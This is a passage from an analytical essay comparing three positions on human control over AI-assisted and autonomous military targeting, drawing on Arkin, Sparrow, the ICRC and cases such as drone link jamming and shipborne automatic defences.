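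The piece limits this to one class of decisions and says people should make most of the others. Its evidence comes from computer security. An industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. If a defender's repair waits for human review, the attack may arrive first. Sparrow similarly predicted in 2007 that once one country fielded weapon systems without human oversight, all the others would have a strong incentive to follow.

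The computer example transfers badly to air strikes because a strike, unlike most bad software repairs, cannot be reversed. The article in War on the Rocks accepts that existing oversight is too slow, and proposes redesigning it. A second AI could argue against each proposed target, look for precedents and warn of effects on allies, helping a person make a better decision in the same time. The article's figure of about 86 seconds per decision, based on 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, assumes that one person makes all the decisions in turn.

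The Cipher Brief also argues that if the reviewer repeats the AI's work, the army loses the time it saved, and if not, the reviewer serves little purpose. But checking a result is often quicker than finding it. Software may need to go through thousands of reports to find a possible launcher, while an officer can open the three reports behind the result in a few minutes. This check helps catch false targets, but not targets the software missed.

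Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that keeping people involved also has military value, because they can make sense of unfamiliar situations and changing tactics. If strikes hit decoys, a faster cycle only wastes ammunition more quickly.

### Jammed links and automatic defences

A drone that needs approval at the last moment also needs a working link to its operator. The enemy can jam the link, so a strict approval requirement may disable the drone when it is near a target. Sparrow called these links an obvious weak point and expected enemies to attack them early.

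Much of this problem disappears if a person can decide earlier, as pilots in Ukraine do when they lock a drone on to a target before the link fails. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that merely locks on to a target chosen in advance is not autonomous, so this doesn't break the rule of human final authority. However, nobody can call off the attack once the link fails. The rule does prevent a drone without a link from choosing a new target, a capability that some armies want.

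Automatic defences pose a more direct challenge. Warships and armoured vehicles already carry guns or interceptors that fire at incoming projectiles by themselves, because people react too slowly. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, quotes Arkin as saying, "Lethal autonomy is already here". If armed forces have good reason to use these systems, a rule that a person must approve every shot is too strict.

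An exception is justified where soldiers can't respond quickly enough to an incoming threat, and the ICRC's 2018 report allows for one, but the conditions are narrow. The systems used in these cases mostly attack missiles and other clearly military objects, usually where there are no civilians. People set the limits in advance, and an operator can switch the systems off. None of this applies to software that picks vehicles on a public road, and even air defences make fatal mistakes, as the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 showed.

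### Machines that might err less than soldiers

The most ambitious case against a strict requirement compares machines with the people they would replace. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues as follows:

1. Soldiers regularly break the law of war, often from fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. Engineers could eventually build machines that break it less often.
3. Such machines would save civilian lives, so it is worth trying hard to develop them.

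Arkin supports the first premise with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment.

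For the second, he points out that a machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure and let the other side shoot first. It would feel no anger, and it could combine data from more sensors than a person can. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress tend to do, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it. Philosophers have taken this side too, including Müller (2016) in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*.

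Arkin's list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from civilians, turning the law into rules that a machine can apply, and making clear who is responsible. He wrote that it was too early to say whether the project would succeed.

Even if it did, the survey is a poor guide to decision support. It covers troops in contact with civilians, and many of those troops were angry after losing friends. The officer in the bridge example is in a headquarters and is more likely to be tired or rushed than angry. The relevant comparison is between the error rates of the software alone, the officer alone and the two together, but no army has published all three for a targeting system.

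Arkin's argument also works better for restraint than for attack. An army could let the machine veto a strike that a person wants, while requiring a person to approve every strike the machine proposes. A frightened soldier then couldn't fire at a vehicle that the software recognises as an ambulance, and the software couldn't attack a crane lorry by itself. But the army would miss more real targets, since either the person or the machine could wrongly reject a strike.

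Evidence of lower error rates would weaken some arguments for human authority much more than others. If a machine reliably judged context better than officers do, much of the legal concern would disappear, but the objection that only a person may decide to kill would remain.

### Control over the whole process

A third position is that both sides pay too much attention to the final approval. A 2022 E-International Relations article on military decision-making describes decisions as the outputs of a process, which it compares to a recipe in which replacing nutmeg with chilli changes the dish. US commanders often work with tables that list in advance what they will do if certain events occur. If an AI system is used to judge whether those events have occurred, it shapes the decision before the commander makes it.

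The argument is that human control has to cover the whole process, because a person can approve or reject only what earlier steps have produced, and people or software settle the most important questions in those steps. In the bridge example, the army would need to know who chose the alert threshold of 0.8 and who decided that a day-old message may support a strike. Before the drone took off, someone would have to decide which kinds of target it may look for, where and for how long. Someone would also need the power to halt the system and a reliable way to do so.

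On this view, the operator of a ship's gun can control it well without approving each shot, so a click of approval is not always necessary for human control. It is not always sufficient either. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) likewise proposes oversight throughout a system's life, alongside meaningful human control and limits built into the system's design.

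Critics can object that this disperses responsibility. If forty people each control a small part, each can blame the others after a bad strike. This could happen with the strike on the school in Minab, where the people who kept the database, the staff who entered the target, the reviewers and the software company may all have contributed. Holding the approving officer responsible for the strike is at least a simple rule.

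An army can meet part of the objection by recording each important choice and naming the person responsible for it. One commander can also sign off on the full set of limits and answer for them. But a commander who signs for the work of forty people and an outside company may be answerable for things the commander can't control, the unfairness Sparrow described. This responsibility is fair only if the commander can inspect the main choices, refuse the system and switch it off.

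The objection therefore succeeds against replacing a responsible person with process control. It is much weaker if the army keeps that person and adds the earlier controls. Doing both takes more staff time than doing either alone, so those who prioritize speed will resist it.

### Three cases compared

The three positions agree more often in particular cases than in general debate.

| Case | A person must decide on each use of force | Speed or accuracy can justify automatic action | People must control the whole process |
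|---|---|---|---|
| A missile approaches a warship | Exception: the crew decides when it switches the gun to automatic | The gun fires by itself | The gun fires within limits on speed, direction and time that people have set |
| Planners propose a strike on a building | A person approves after checking the evidence | A person can approve, since there is time; software checks for errors | A person approves, and others keep the target data current |
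| A drone loses its link near a target | It may attack only the target that a person has already selected | It may search for and attack a new target | It does what people decided before launch, within fixed limits |

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. Anyone who demands human approval for each burst of the ship's defensive gun must accept that some missiles will hit. Few people defend that view, and the ICRC does not. Supporters of all three positions can therefore accept automatic fire, if the operator can stop it and the gun is on automatic only while there is a real threat. They also have an interest in how the gun's limits are set, because if the limits are too wide, it may fire at a returning friendly aircraft.

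The speed argument has little force when the target is a building, because a building doesn't move and planners may have months. Most buildings are civilian unless the enemy uses them for military purposes, so the judgement depends heavily on context. People who trust machines more than soldiers and people who want a human to decide can both support an automatic comparison of the target file with a recent satellite image. Supporters of process control would add that approval alone is weak protection if the file is ten years out of date. The positions diverge when a staff has to approve hundreds of buildings on the first day of a war. A strict rule would delay some strikes until someone had checked them, while supporters of speed might accept unchecked strikes.

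If the operator has locked the drone on to a particular launcher before the link fails, the attack can be acceptable under all three positions. But a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so a street that was empty when the operator last saw it may not be empty when the drone arrives. A careful commander would set a maximum delay, after which the drone breaks off the attack.

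If the operator has not selected a target, the positions conflict. Under a strict rule, the drone has to return or destroy itself. A supporter of the speed argument would let it look for another launcher, because the enemy could otherwise protect its launchers just by jamming. Under process control, the answer depends on the limits that someone approved before take-off. Permission to attack only rocket launchers might be acceptable for ten minutes over empty desert, but it would not be acceptable over the road to the bridge, because the drone might attack a crane lorry and nobody could stop it.
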